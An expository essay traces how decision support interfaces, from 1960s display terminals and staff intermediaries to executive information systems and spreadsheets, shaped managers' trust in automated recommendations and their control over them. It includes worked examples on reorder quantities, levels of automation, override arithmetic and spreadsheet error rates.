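# How decision support interfaces have shaped managers' trust in automated decisions and their control over them

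## What is a decision support system, and what do trust and control mean for its users?

A decision support system is software that helps a person decide by supplying data, models or a recommendation, and leaves the decision to that person. Managers use such systems to order stock, plan production, prepare budgets and judge loan applications. The idea dates from the 1960s, when people at separate terminals could first share one large computer and get answers quickly enough to keep working on a problem. Since then managers have moved from typing commands to using spreadsheets, dashboards and, lately, questions in ordinary language. Some systems now also carry out the decision.

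A manager who is responsible for the result has to judge when to follow the system's advice and when to reject it, and that judgment depends largely on how much the manager trusts the system. The manager also needs control, meaning a working way to reject the advice. Trust and control both depend partly on the interface, which is everything the manager uses to see what the system offers and to give it instructions.

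### Structured and unstructured decisions

Whether a computer should support a decision or make it depends first on the kind of decision. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations decide, drew the distinction that most later writers use, between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and someone has worked out a definite procedure for it. A nonprogrammed decision is new, important or hard to pin down, so no ready procedure fits and people rely on their general problem-solving ability. Simon meant these as the ends of a continuum. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971), Gorry and Scott Morton renamed the ends "structured" and "unstructured" because they wanted terms that described the problem and not the computer.

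They also borrowed Simon's three phases of a decision. Intelligence, in the military sense, means looking for conditions that call for a decision. Design means working out possible courses of action, and choice means picking one. A decision is fully structured when a rule exists for each of the three phases.

Gorry and Scott Morton's example is the reordering of stock in a simple case, where demand is steady, deliveries are dependable and costs are known. Suppose a shop sells 10 units of an item a day and the supplier takes six days to deliver. The shop must reorder when stock falls to 60 units, so the intelligence phase shrinks to a comparison of two numbers. The size of the order comes from a textbook formula, the economic order quantity, which balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of storing goods:

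Q = √(2DS / H)

Here D is yearly demand, S the cost of placing one order and H the cost of holding one unit for a year. With D at 3,600 units, S at $50 and H at $4, Q comes to 300 units. The formula gives a single answer, so there is nothing left to choose.

A decision is semi-structured when one or two of the phases lack a rule. If a competitor opens across the street, the formula still turns a demand figure into an order, but someone has to notice that the old demand figure no longer holds. Gorry and Scott Morton thought interactive terminals had the most potential for semi-structured decisions. When finding the problem was the hard part, they proposed that the person and the computer search for it together and the computer handle design and choice. For a decision with no rule in any phase, they thought a system could only offer access to data and useful ways of displaying it.

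How structured a decision is and the level of management it belongs to are separate questions. Gorry and Scott Morton combined Simon's distinction with a classification by Robert Anthony, a management scholar at Harvard, who had separated strategic planning, the control of managers' work, and the control of daily operations. Simulation models can largely settle an oil company's mix of tankers and pipelines, even though this is a strategic decision. Scheduling jobs on a workshop's machines is a daily task, but in 1971 it still needed judgement because no good model existed.

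The boundary also moves. Gorry and Scott Morton recalled that inventory reordering had once been the skilled work of a well-paid middle manager, until the order formula did better on average, for standard items, than most people. They expected work on support systems to speed up this movement, because an analyst who builds one has to write down how the manager decides, and a written rule might then be automated. They did not expect managers to lose their jobs as a result, since new problems would always replace solved ones. They may be right about the supply of problems, but that does not tell us how much say a manager keeps over a decision that has already crossed the boundary.

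### Supporting a decision and automating it

The working paper of February 1971 still used the name "Management Decision Systems". In *Decision Systems Redux*, a review of sixty years of terminology, Power, Heavin and Keenan (2019) trace the first use of "decision support system" to the article that Gorry and Scott Morton published in the *Sloan Management Review* that year. The new name distinguished these systems from the management information systems that large companies had been installing since the mid-1960s, which mostly produced periodic reports from accounting and transaction records. Gorry and Scott Morton doubted that more reports would help, because they thought most managers already had enough information but lacked good methods for making sense of it.

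Power and colleagues use "decision system" as the umbrella term for decision support and decision automation. They define an automated decision system as a set of rules that uses specified inputs to choose among predefined solutions for one repetitive task, such as pricing a product, approving a loan or trading a stock. Current systems often go beyond fixed rules, so it is more useful to define an automated decision system broadly, as one that makes and carries out a decision unless someone intervenes.

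On that definition, the sophistication of the software is irrelevant. A crude reorder rule that sends orders to the supplier by itself is an automated decision system, while an elaborate forecasting model that only displays a number for someone to use is decision support. The literature does not always use the labels this way. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) applies the term "decision support systems" to tools that mainly collected and presented information from the 1970s to the 1990s, tools that recommended actions in the 2000s, and recent tools that can execute actions on their own. The last kind automates the decision whenever it acts without waiting for approval.

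Many real systems do both. Power and colleagues imagine one that handles 95% of cases alone and passes the complicated remainder to people. They see the handover as difficult and cite Air France Flight 447 as an extreme example, where the automation returned control to a crew who could not work out what to do quickly enough. Few business decisions are that urgent, but a manager who sees only the exceptions has a milder form of the same disadvantage, because they no longer handle the routine cases that would have kept them in practice.

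### The parts of a system and what its interface settles

In the early 1980s, Ralph Sprague and Eric Carlson described the usual parts of a decision support system as a database, a model base and software that manages the dialogue with the user. In the shop, the data are the sales and stock records, the models are the reorder rule and the quantity formula, and the dialogue takes place on the screen where the manager reads "order 300" and responds.

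What-if analysis, which means changing an input to a model and seeing the new result, needs all three. Suppose the manager thinks demand will rise from 10 units a day to 14. The reorder point rises in proportion, from 60 units to 84, but the recommended order rises only from 300 to about 355, because it grows with the square root of demand. A manager who had never tried this might well think 355 was a mistake and raise it.

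For the manager, the design of the interface settles four things.

- What the manager can see. The screen may show the number 300 and nothing else, or also the demand figure behind it and the date of that figure.
- What the manager can ask. Some systems will recalculate for a different demand or supplier, and others only display a result.
- What the manager can change. This might be the single order, the forecast that feeds all orders, or the rule itself.
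- What happens if the manager does nothing. Either no order goes out or the system places one.

Control here means a manager's effective power to set goals and limits, and to change, stop or reverse a decision. A cancel button gives little control to a manager who learns of an order after the truck has left, or who cannot tell a bad order from a good one. Control does not require involvement in every decision. A manager who caps weekly spending and lets the system order freely below the cap still controls the limit, though not the individual orders.

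### Levels of automation

There are many arrangements between a system that gives advice on a screen and one that acts alone. The best-known scale for them comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people steer remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms when a computer does part of the work. The scale's ten levels became widely known in the version published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table shows the shop's order at seven of these levels.

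| Level | What the computer does | The shop's order | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The manager counts the stock and works out the order | No order |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | The screen lists 250, 300 and 350 units | No order |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The screen shows 300; the manager writes the order | No order |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The manager presses "approve" and the order goes out | No order |
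| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The order goes out at 5 p.m. unless the manager cancels it | 300 units ordered |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The order goes out and a message follows | 300 units ordered |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The order goes out with no message and no way to stop it | 300 units ordered |

At level 2, the computer presents every alternative. At level 8, it reports what it did only when asked, and at level 9, only when its program calls for a report.

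The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for managers, although the two screens could look almost identical. Both show a recommendation of 300 units and let the manager refuse it. If the manager is busy or absent, the order is blocked at level 5 but goes through at level 6. This is also where decision support ends and automated decision begins on the definitions above. Neither default is always safer. Waiting for approval protects the shop from a mistaken order but can leave the shelf empty when the manager is on holiday. In military use, a missed veto can be fatal. Cohen and colleagues cite the Patriot missile system, whose American operators failed to veto automated engagements that killed British and American pilots.

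A single scale cannot show that a system automates one part of the work heavily and another not at all. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore applied levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. One shop might count its stock automatically from the tills, forecast demand by computer and leave the order to the manager. Another might have staff count the shelves by hand and let software order from their figures. The second shop ranks higher on the ten-level scale, though its staff can catch a counting error that would go unnoticed in the first. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace it. A manager who once worked out orders now checks them, and may need different information to do so.

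### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers have defined trust in several incompatible ways. Lee and See (2004) reviewed these definitions in *Trust in automation*. Some treat trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and still others as the act of doing so. Lee and See defined it as an attitude, the belief that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A manager who trusts a decision support system therefore believes that it will serve the purpose at hand. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output.

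The distinction between trust and reliance is based on a model by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Besides trust, workload, lack of time and managers' confidence in their own skill can all affect whether they rely on a system. A manager with 400 orders to clear before noon may approve every one while doubting many of them. Another may trust the system but ignore it because retyping its figures into the ordering program takes too long.

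So the two need different measurements. Cohen and colleagues list questionnaires, which ask people how they regard the technology, and behavioural measures, which record whether people adopt its recommendations or leave it to run. A common behavioural measure is adherence, the share of recommendations that managers accept unchanged. High adherence does not prove high trust, as the manager with 400 orders shows. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Cohen and colleagues describe trust as a willingness to rely on automation, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude, so comparing studies requires checking what each one measured.

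Users can trust automation too much as well as too little. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, a usage they trace to work by Bonnie Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Neville Moray in 1994. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They connect this with Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 distinction between misuse, which is relying on automation where it is not fit for the task, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so reduced their benefit.

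Misuse corresponds roughly to overreliance (following the system when it is wrong), and disuse to underreliance (rejecting it when it is right). These terms describe behaviour, while overtrust and distrust describe attitudes.

A manager needs more than a correct overall impression of the system. Lee and See add "resolution", how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity", whether trust attaches to a particular function or to the whole system. Suppose a system is right four times in five, and its manager gives every recommendation a four-in-five chance of being right. The manager's trust is correct on average but doesn't help identify which recommendations are wrong. Calibrated trust in the fuller sense is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not, so a manager might trust its orders for milk but doubt its orders for umbrellas.

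Much of the evidence behind these concepts comes from cockpits, ships and control rooms, and it applies imperfectly to management. Managers often learn how a decision turned out only weeks later, when other factors have also affected the outcome. This probably makes it harder for them to calibrate their trust in a system.

### When an override helps

A manager overrides the system by replacing its recommendation with another decision. This is the clearest use of control, and simple arithmetic shows when it is worthwhile.

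Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 decisions and the manager overrides 25 of them. Assume that an override corrects every wrong recommendation and spoils every right one. If 15 of the 25 recommendations were wrong, the manager gains 15 right decisions and loses 10, and 85 end up right. If only 5 were wrong, the manager gains 5 and loses 20, and 65 end up right. In general, if the system is right R times and the manager overrides n recommendations, of which w were wrong, then

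right decisions = R + w − (n − w) = R + 2w − n

This exceeds R only when w is more than half of n. The manager's overrides therefore improve on leaving the system alone only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong, which means at least 13 out of 25.

The threshold stays the same as the system improves, but it gets harder to reach. Twenty of the 100 recommendations were wrong, so a manager who picked 25 at random would pick about 5 wrong ones. The result of 65 is therefore what overriding at random would produce on average, and a manager would have to find errors at three times the rate of chance to reach 85. If the system were right 95 times in 100, a manager who overrode 25 recommendations would end up with only 80 right decisions, even after catching all five errors.

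Both managers in the example accept 75% of recommendations. A company that tracked only this adherence rate could not tell the manager who added five right decisions from the one who lost fifteen.

It is a strong assumption that overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it. A manager may be correct that 300 units is too many and then order 100 when 200 was needed. If only 9 of the 15 justified overrides lead to a right decision, while the 10 unjustified ones still do harm, the total falls from 85 to 79, slightly below the 80 that the system gets right alone. An unjustified override may also do little harm, such as changing a correct 300 to 310. If all 5 justified overrides succeed and only 4 of the 20 unjustified ones spoil a right recommendation, the total is 81, so the manager improves the result despite usually being wrong about the system.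 If c is the share of wrong recommendations that the override puts right, and s is the share of right ones that it spoils, overrides improve the total when c × w > s × (n − w), where n is the number of overrides and w is the number that were justified.

Counting decisions also treats them all as equally important. A missing part that halts a factory can cost more than a hundred surplus boxes of screws, so if a manager's overrides are usually wrong but one prevents such a stoppage, the savings may outweigh the losses from the rest. A proper account would compare the losses avoided with the losses caused, but companies often lack the figures. For example, when a manager cuts an order and the shelf runs empty, the sales records show what the shop sold, not what customers would have bought.

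## What could managers control through commands, menus and staff intermediaries?

Managers can override a recommendation only after they have seen it and formed a view of it. In the mid-1960s that was difficult, because most business computers delivered their results on paper at fixed intervals. *Management Misinformation Systems* (Ackoff, 1967) described a daily stock report of about 600 pages that managers received. Such a report could not show how stock would change if the factory made 10% more. To find out, a manager had to go to a specialist, who changed a program and waited for a turn on the machine. Terminals offered a way to avoid this wait.

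### Production planning on a display screen

One of the first trials with managers took place at Westinghouse Electric, an American manufacturer whose laundry-equipment division had to set a production schedule for washing machines and dryers every month. Scott Morton recalled in 2007, in *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers*, that the production manager, the marketing manager and the division's president shared this decision. He had built the system for them while he was a doctoral student at Harvard.

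Scott Morton and Stephens (1968), in *The Impact of Interactive Visual Display Systems on the Management Planning Process*, described a terminal with a screen, a keyboard and a light pen, which let the user point at items on the screen instead of typing. A telephone line connected the terminal to two large computers. The managers could call up past sales, earlier production schedules, current stock and a computer forecast that gave a first approximation of future sales. The marketing manager then allowed for planned promotions and competitors, and the production manager allowed for the state of the factory and its workforce.

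A typical display was a cumulative graph, which adds each month's figures to the total so far. If one line shows opening stock plus all production to date, and another shows all sales to date, the gap between them is the stock on hand. The division runs out of stock where the lines meet. The managers worked through each model and colour and then checked the totals, because a schedule that seemed right for every model could still add up to more than the factory could make.

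Answers came back in one to ten seconds, and Scott Morton and Stephens thought this speed changed how the managers decided. The managers tried more alternatives than before, and while browsing the data they found problems they had not been looking for. They also spent less time arguing about what a proposal would do, because they could enter it and see the result. The data were at least a week old, but this did no harm because the decision was monthly.

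The managers kept full control of the plan, since the system only calculated consequences and never issued production orders. They had less control over the software, which had taken about two person-years to design and write. As they got used to it, they wanted more complex models than it offered, which they depended on specialists to supply.

These accounts report what the people closest to the system believed they had seen. Stephens worked for Westinghouse, and the 1968 paper gives no figures for stock, costs or profit before and after the system was introduced. Scott Morton did compare the division's old way of making decisions with the new one in his 1971 book, *Management Decision Systems*. But the project had also made the managers rethink their methods, and a comparison within one division cannot easily separate the effect of that rethinking from the effect of the screen.

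### Steering a model and checking it

John Little, who built marketing models at MIT, tried to describe what would make managers willing to use a model. In *Models and Managers* (1970), he proposed a "decision calculus", a set of model-based procedures for using data and a manager's judgements to help with a decision. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* lists four of his criteria: simplicity, robustness, ease of control and completeness of relevant detail. It is hard to get an absurd answer from a robust model. Little also wanted managers to be able to update the model as new information arrived and to communicate with it easily.

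By ease of control he meant that managers should know which inputs would produce a given output. His example was a model for setting an advertising budget. It starts from a manager's answers to four questions about a brand's market share: what it would be with no advertising, with just enough to hold the present share, with half as much again, and with as much as the market could absorb. In a simplified, one-period form, the model draws a curve through the answers:

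share = m + (M − m) × aᵍ / (d + aᵍ)

Here m is the share with no advertising, M is the share with unlimited advertising, and a is spending as a multiple of the level that holds the present share. The computer works out d and g, which set the shape of the curve. Suppose the manager's four answers are 12%, 20%, 22% and 28%. Then d is 1, g is about 1.26, and cutting the budget by a quarter would reduce the share from 20% to about 18.6%. If the manager finds this too pessimistic, the answer about extra spending is the obvious one to reconsider. Lowering it from 22% to 21% makes the brand less sensitive to advertising, which raises the forecast after the cut to 19.3%.

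Managers could adjust their answers until the model supported what they already meant to do, an objection that Little anticipated. He thought most managers would gladly use objective figures where these existed, and that the manager should stay in charge where they did not. He suspected that managers would avoid a model they could not control, for fear that it would push them into actions they did not believe in. He may be right about what managers will use, but their answers can still be inaccurate. A manager who overrates advertising will end up with a model that overstates its effect.

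Ackoff, an operations researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, worried about managers who lacked control over their information systems. Designers commonly assumed that managers needed to know how to use a system but not how it worked. As a result, managers could not evaluate the system and were often afraid to try in case they showed their ignorance. Ackoff concluded that they had handed much of their control of the organisation to the system's designers and operators.

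Ackoff's example was a company division that had spent about $2,000,000 on equipment for a computerised production and inventory system. A year later the division asked to replace it with newer equipment at several times the price, and the chairman of the board, who felt unable to judge the request, called in Ackoff. The system kept a reorder point and a maximum stock level for each part, and ordered parts automatically. Ackoff asked for a list of about 30 parts that had been overstocked when the system was installed, and plotted the stock of the first one from old daily reports. The system had reordered it as soon as stock reached the maximum level, rather than the reorder point. The designer said that Ackoff had happened to find one of the system's few errors, but the program had used the maximum as the reorder point for more than half the parts on the list. As a result, stock of a part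 meant to vary between zero and 300 units, averaging 150, would have stayed close to 300.

Ackoff also compared withdrawals of parts that were used only together, such as matching nuts and bolts. The recorded numbers differed widely in more than half the pairs. By the end of the day he estimated that the system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced, mostly because of excess stock.

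Ackoff, the consultant who told this story, did not name the company and described his calculations as quick and dirty. The story is still instructive because the division had plenty of information. The system printed numerous reports on the stock and on its own orders, but the managers lacked the confidence to ask for a graph of one part. Ackoff thought the managers would never have let a manual system get so far out of hand.

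His remedy was to train managers to evaluate a system before it was installed, and to compare its predictions with what happened. One company was already doing part of this for about 200 marketing areas. Managers entered tentative decisions, read the forecast and revised their plans until they were satisfied. At the end of the month the computer compared results with forecasts, and operations researchers investigated any gap too large to be chance. Little's criteria did not require that last step, which can reveal that a manager's own judgement was wrong. But managers still relied on the researchers to explain why the model had failed.

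### One planning request in four kinds of dialogue

By the early 1980s many systems had a terminal, and designers could choose among several ways of exchanging instructions and answers. *User Interfaces for Decision Support Systems* (Stohr and White, 1982) compared the main ones: question and answer, menus, on-screen forms, and command languages.

Suppose a production manager has 4,000 washing machines of one model in stock at the start of April. The factory makes 5,000 a month and the division sells 5,500, so stock will fall to 2,500 by the end of June. The manager wants at least half a month's sales in reserve, which is 2,750 units, and asks whether making 10% more from April would be enough and which other models would still fall short. It would be enough for this model, because production would match sales and stock would stay at 4,000. The table applies Stohr and White's comparison to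 this request.

| Dialogue | How the manager makes the request | What it makes easy | What it hides | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Answers one question at a time: which models, what change, from which month | A simple request without training | The questions still to come | Patience, since each variation may mean going through the questions again |
| Menu | Picks "production plan", then "all models", then "+10%" | Seeing every choice on offer | Anything the builder left off, such as a start in April | Reading through the full results to find the shortfalls |
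| Form | Fills in blanks for the change, the starting month and the lowest acceptable stock | Checking the whole request before sending it | Assumptions with no blank of their own, such as the sales forecast | A suitable terminal and a fast line |
| Command | Types one line giving the models, the change, the month and the limit | Combining conditions freely | The available options, since the screen starts empty | The exact words and their order |

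A mistake in a command can also produce a wrong result that goes unnoticed. If the manager types "+10" and the software reads it as 10 machines a month instead of 10%, June's stock comes out at 2,530. That number is believable and below the limit of 2,750, so the manager might conclude that a 10% increase would not be enough. A form with "per cent" printed beside the blank would prevent this. A menu would too, though a manager who wanted 8% might find that it offered only 5% and 10%.

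Hardware also affected the choice of interface. A common screen held 1,920 characters, in 24 lines of 80. A connection running at 1,200 bits per second carried about 120 characters a second, so a full screen took about 16 seconds to appear. Menus suited beginners but sent far more text than commands, and Stohr and White recommended connections faster than 1,200 bits per second for both menus and forms.

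Stohr and White found no interface style that was best for every user and task. The more a style allowed people to express, the more they had to learn. Stohr and White cited an experiment in which users' preferences moved from menus to commands over time. Designers could combine the two by letting experienced users type several menu choices on one line.

Managers, however, might use a system too rarely to make that move. Stohr and White recommended giving them a simple overview and quick access to information prepared in advance, while staff who used the system often would learn its more powerful features. This was a sensible arrangement, but it left the ability to ask complicated questions mostly with the staff.

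### Working through staff

Stohr and White distinguished four roles in decision support. Designers write the general software. Builders use it to set up a company's databases and models. Intermediaries, who are staff, retrieve data and create models on a manager's behalf. Managers make the decisions, whether or not they use the terminal themselves. One person could fill several roles, but where different people filled them, the designers, builders and intermediaries each determined part of the answer before the manager saw it.

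In the washing-machine example, the designer determines which conditions a request can contain, and the builder chooses the sales history used in the forecast. If the manager asks only whether there will be "enough stock in June", the intermediary has to decide what "enough" means. Stock of 4,000 machines would more than cover half a month's sales but fall 1,500 short of a full month's. A manager who is told only "yes" can still reject the plan, but has no sign that the answer depended on someone else's choice.

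Delay also shifted some control from managers to analysts. EDP Analyzer (1976), a trade newsletter, reported on an analyst at Massey-Ferguson, a farm machinery maker, who wrote programs to forecast sales and direct variable costs. He used APL, a very compact programming language, and had the programs and data ready by the end of the seventh week. Once the programs existed, a new forecast would have taken much less time. But when each new kind of question needs an analyst's time, managers will probably ask fewer of them, and which ones get answered depends partly on the analyst's schedule.

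Scott Morton and Stephens had expected display terminals to reduce the need for staff intermediaries. They thought the duties of a staff man at Westinghouse, who had analysed data and mediated between the marketing and production managers, would change once both managers could look at the same screen. But in *Decision Support Systems*, Fick and Sprague's proceedings of a 1980 conference, Peter Keen of MIT reviewed 30 published descriptions of such systems and found that managers still frequently used them through intermediaries, or "chauffeurs", who operated the terminal for them. He also found little interactive problem-solving. Users did not feel that they were using the systems to make decisions, but valued them for flexibility, insight, learning and better communication, for example of the reasoning behind an analysis.

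Published cases tend to cover systems that someone thought worth writing about, so direct use by managers may have been even rarer among systems that went unreported. Stohr and White called heavy use by managers an early dream of the profession that had rarely come true.

Intermediaries spared managers from learning the command syntax, and a good one would notice that "+10" had been misread as 10 machines. Keen listed skilled intermediaries among the things that made computers useful to managers at all. Managers kept more control when the intermediary could explain the figures and rerun them while the decision was still open.

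Stohr and White recommended that users be able to reverse commands easily, see at once whether an action had worked, know where they were in a menu, and stop a process safely. These protections help the person at the keyboard, but a manager who relies on a staff intermediary benefits only if the intermediary passes the benefit on.

### Designing for different ways of deciding

Sprague and Carlson described the usual parts of a decision support system. They also proposed a four-element scheme in which designers would begin with how users worked on a problem.

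- Representations are the forms in which users see the problem, such as a graph, a table or a map.
- Operations are what users can do with a representation, such as changing a month's production.
- Memory aids keep what users would otherwise have to remember, such as the results of three earlier plans.
- Control mechanisms let users choose and combine the other elements as they like.

"Control" here means handling the tools, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in this subject. A manager could have excellent controls for exploring a plan that head office had already fixed.

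Sprague's own paper for Fick and Sprague gives an example of this approach, an experimental system for planning police patrols in Santa Clara County, California. A police sergeant called up a map with figures for each zone, including calls for service and the time spent on them, and could then try out different patrol areas on it. A later experiment used linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best solution within fixed constraints, and produced a less satisfactory plan than the sergeant's. Sprague did not say who had judged the plans or by what standard, so the comparison is weak evidence that people plan patrols better, though it fits the idea that the sergeant could take account of things the formula left out.

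This kind of freedom took a lot of programming. Stohr and White noted that interface software made up more than 60% of the general system from which IBM's researchers had built the patrol planner. With that work done, the researchers could adapt the system in less than a month to route photocopier repairmen.

Sprague wanted systems to leave the decision process to the user. No system can do so completely, because it can only offer the tools its builders included. In work that culminated in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support* (1991), the information-systems researcher Mark Silver gave designers two concepts for describing these limits. Restrictiveness is how much, and in what way, a system limits the ways users can reach a decision. Decisional guidance is how a system informs or sways users as they choose and use the tools it offers.

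Restrictiveness and guidance can vary separately. A menu with three forecasting methods and no advice is restrictive but gives little guidance. A command language with 30 methods and a message recommending one for seasonal products is much less restrictive and gives more guidance. Silver also separated informative guidance, which supplies relevant facts ("this method needs three years of sales data"), from suggestive guidance, which recommends what to do ("use this method"). Designers can guide people without meaning to, for instance through the order of a menu's options.

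Restricting a system makes it easier to learn and can keep people from using a method that does not suit their data. The main argument against tight restrictions comes from Keen's review, which found that people almost always used systems in ways designers had not intended, and that designers could not have predicted many of the most valued uses. A system that permitted only the intended uses would have ruled these out. Guidance leaves these uses open, though a hurried manager may follow a suggestion as if it were the only choice. In 1968 Scott Morton and Stephens already anticipated "intelligent" terminals that would follow a user's work on a problem and suggest alternatives. At the time this was a research project, and the Westinghouse system only responded to requests.

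### Executive information systems

In the late 1970s, senior managers got their own systems, called executive information systems, which showed them selected figures about their company on a screen. The conglomerate Northwest Industries and the aircraft maker Lockheed-Georgia built early ones, and Lockheed-Georgia began developing its system in the autumn of 1978. According to Power, the first systems used predefined screens that analysts maintained. Ready-made software in the mid-1980s made it easier to build such screens and import data, and other companies followed.

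These systems let executives check a figure without first asking the person whose work it measured. If a division head says that deliveries are going well, an executive with a suitable screen can look up the share of orders delivered on time, compare it with last year's and see whether other divisions did better. This gives the executive more control over the organisation, even if they cannot change anything in the system itself.

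The executive still depends on the analysts' definitions. For example, the screen might show 94% of orders on time, measured against the latest date agreed with the customer, when only 80% met the date first promised. The executive can ask the analysts for the second figure but cannot work it out from the first, and has no reason to ask without suspecting that the two differ.

Choosing a few figures in advance was reasonable in itself. Ackoff thought managers suffered more from too much irrelevant information than from too little relevant information, and that managers who did not understand a problem asked for everything. When market researchers at an oil company asked marketing managers what determined a service station's sales, the managers named almost 70 variables. The researchers added more and built a forecast on about 35 of them. Another team then predicted sales better using traffic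 flow alone. But a short list helps only if someone has found the right variables, and an executive looking at the finished screen has little way to tell whether anyone has.

Some executives went beyond the prepared screens. John Rockart and Michael Treacy reported in *The CEO Goes On-Line* (1982) that Ben Heineman, the head of Northwest Industries, used a terminal almost every day. He read reports on the group's nine operating companies and did his own analyses in a fairly simple computer language. He could therefore question a figure by recalculating it, which a reader of fixed screens could not do. Few managers at any level had learned a computer language for this purpose. Stohr and White observed in 1982 that much less powerful programs, VisiCalc and the other spreadsheets for small computers, drew many managers into doing their own calculations.

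## Did user-centred design and spreadsheets give managers control, or the feeling of it?

The spreadsheet arrived while researchers were working out how to design software around its users. Both developments gave managers more control over the system. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, researchers began to test whether managers also made better decisions as a result.

### Designing around the user

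Gould and Lewis (1985), in *Designing for usability*, argued that designers need to follow three principles to make a system useful and easy to use. The first is an early and continual focus on users. Designers building an ordering screen for shop managers, for example, would watch them place orders before drawing any screens, and would keep going back to them. The second is empirical measurement, so the designers would give managers a mock-up and record how long an order takes and how often it goes wrong. The third is iterative design, which means repeatedly changing the screen in response to the results and testing it again.

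Gould and Lewis contrasted this approach with trying to get a design right the first time and with relying on written guidelines. They presented data showing that designers did not always think of the principles, even though they sound obvious. *On designing for usability* (1986), an early report of the principles in use, still listed a fourth, "interactive design". More than twenty years later, Cockton (2008) wrote that the principles still underpinned the standards for judging work on human-computer interaction.

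Donald Norman and Stephen Draper gave the approach its usual name in *User Centered System Design* (1986), a collection of essays. In his chapter, Norman described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution is the gap between what people want to do and the actions the machine accepts. For example, a shop manager may want to halve an order but be unable to work out how. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the machine has done and what people can tell about it. The same manager might press a button and not know whether the order had changed.

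The 2019 edition of the international standard ISO 9241-210 turns these ideas into a process. Designers study who will use the system and in what setting, specify what those people need, produce a design, and evaluate it against those needs, going back a step whenever the evaluation reveals a problem. The standard uses the term "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because a system also affects people who don't use it, such as staff whose shifts a manager plans with it.

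A team can follow user-centred design carefully and still produce a system that leads to bad decisions. Usability tests mostly measure whether people can operate a system. If ten shop managers each place an order in under a minute, make no errors and like the screen, the test is a success, even if all ten orders are too large. To catch that problem, the designers would need to know what a good order was, and for many management decisions nobody knows the right choice until much later.

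Peter Keen reviewed published systems and found that people rarely used them as designers intended. He thought decision support needed its own kind of design. Managers facing a semi-structured decision cannot say in advance what they will want from a system, because they find out by using it. In his "adaptive design", as Stohr and White summarise it, a system evolves through dialogues between user and system, user and builder, and builder and system. A manager might start by asking for last year's sales, notice that a few customers account for most of the returns, and ask the builder for a way to group customers by returns. The builder adds it, and the manager then asks something new.

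The two approaches overlap. *Software Usability Engineering* describes designers at Digital, a computer company, who also began with a small part of a system and "grew" it while they continued to study its users. Gould and Lewis repeated the cycle to bring a product closer to what its users needed, whereas Keen expected those needs to change as managers learned. On his view, if a system stopped changing, managers might have stopped learning from it.

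### What the spreadsheet changed

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces that keep the object of interest visible and let people act on it by pointing or pressing keys instead of writing commands. In these interfaces, each action has an immediate, visible effect that is easy to reverse. One of his examples was VisiCalc, the first widely sold spreadsheet, released in 1979.

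A small pricing model shows what this meant for a manager. The manager enters 1,000 units, a price of $50, a unit cost of $30 and fixed costs of $15,000, and types a formula for profit:

profit = units × (price − unit cost) − fixed costs

The cell shows a profit of $5,000. The manager considers cutting the price to $47 and expects sales to rise by 10%. After the manager enters both changes, the cell shows $3,700, so the cut would reduce profit. Sales would have to rise by almost 18%, to about 1,177 units, to keep profit at $5,000. The manager can work this out alone in a minute.

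Spreadsheets gave managers much more control. Managers who had previously asked a staff intermediary for another calculation and waited for the result could now change the inputs and the formula themselves, for instance by adding a discount for large customers. In effect, they had taken over the jobs of builder and intermediary. This removed the risk that someone else had quietly decided what "enough stock" meant, but it also meant losing the person who might have noticed a mistake.

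Managers can also easily misjudge what such a model contains. Its formula doesn't connect price with sales. The 10% was the manager's own assumption, and entering 30% instead would have produced a profit of $7,100. Being able to enter any number in the cell doesn't give the manager control over how customers will react to the new price.

### Errors and their authors' confidence

Gould, who co-wrote the three principles of user-centred design, later studied spreadsheets. For *An experimental study of people creating spreadsheets* (1987), Polly Brown and Gould had nine experienced users build three spreadsheets each. The users were quite confident that their work was accurate, but 44% of the 27 spreadsheets contained errors the users had introduced. They had spent little time planning or doing a separate, systematic check.

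Nine people in a laboratory are a small sample, but the spreadsheets that companies rely on also contain errors. Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson examined 50 spreadsheets in actual use and found errors in between 0.8% and 1.8% of the cells with formulas, depending on what they counted as an error. Those rates sound low. If each formula has the same independent chance p of being wrong, however, the chance that a spreadsheet with n formulas contains at least one error is

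1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 100 formulas, this comes to about 55% at the lower rate and 84% at the higher one. The real figures will differ because people copy formulas along with their mistakes, so errors cluster. But a manager with a model of several hundred formulas should probably assume that at least one is wrong.

Whether a spreadsheet error matters depends on where it is. In *Impact of errors in operational spreadsheets* (2009), Powell and colleagues estimated the effects of errors in 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. Many errors changed no numbers and many others affected only unimportant parts, but some substantially changed key results.

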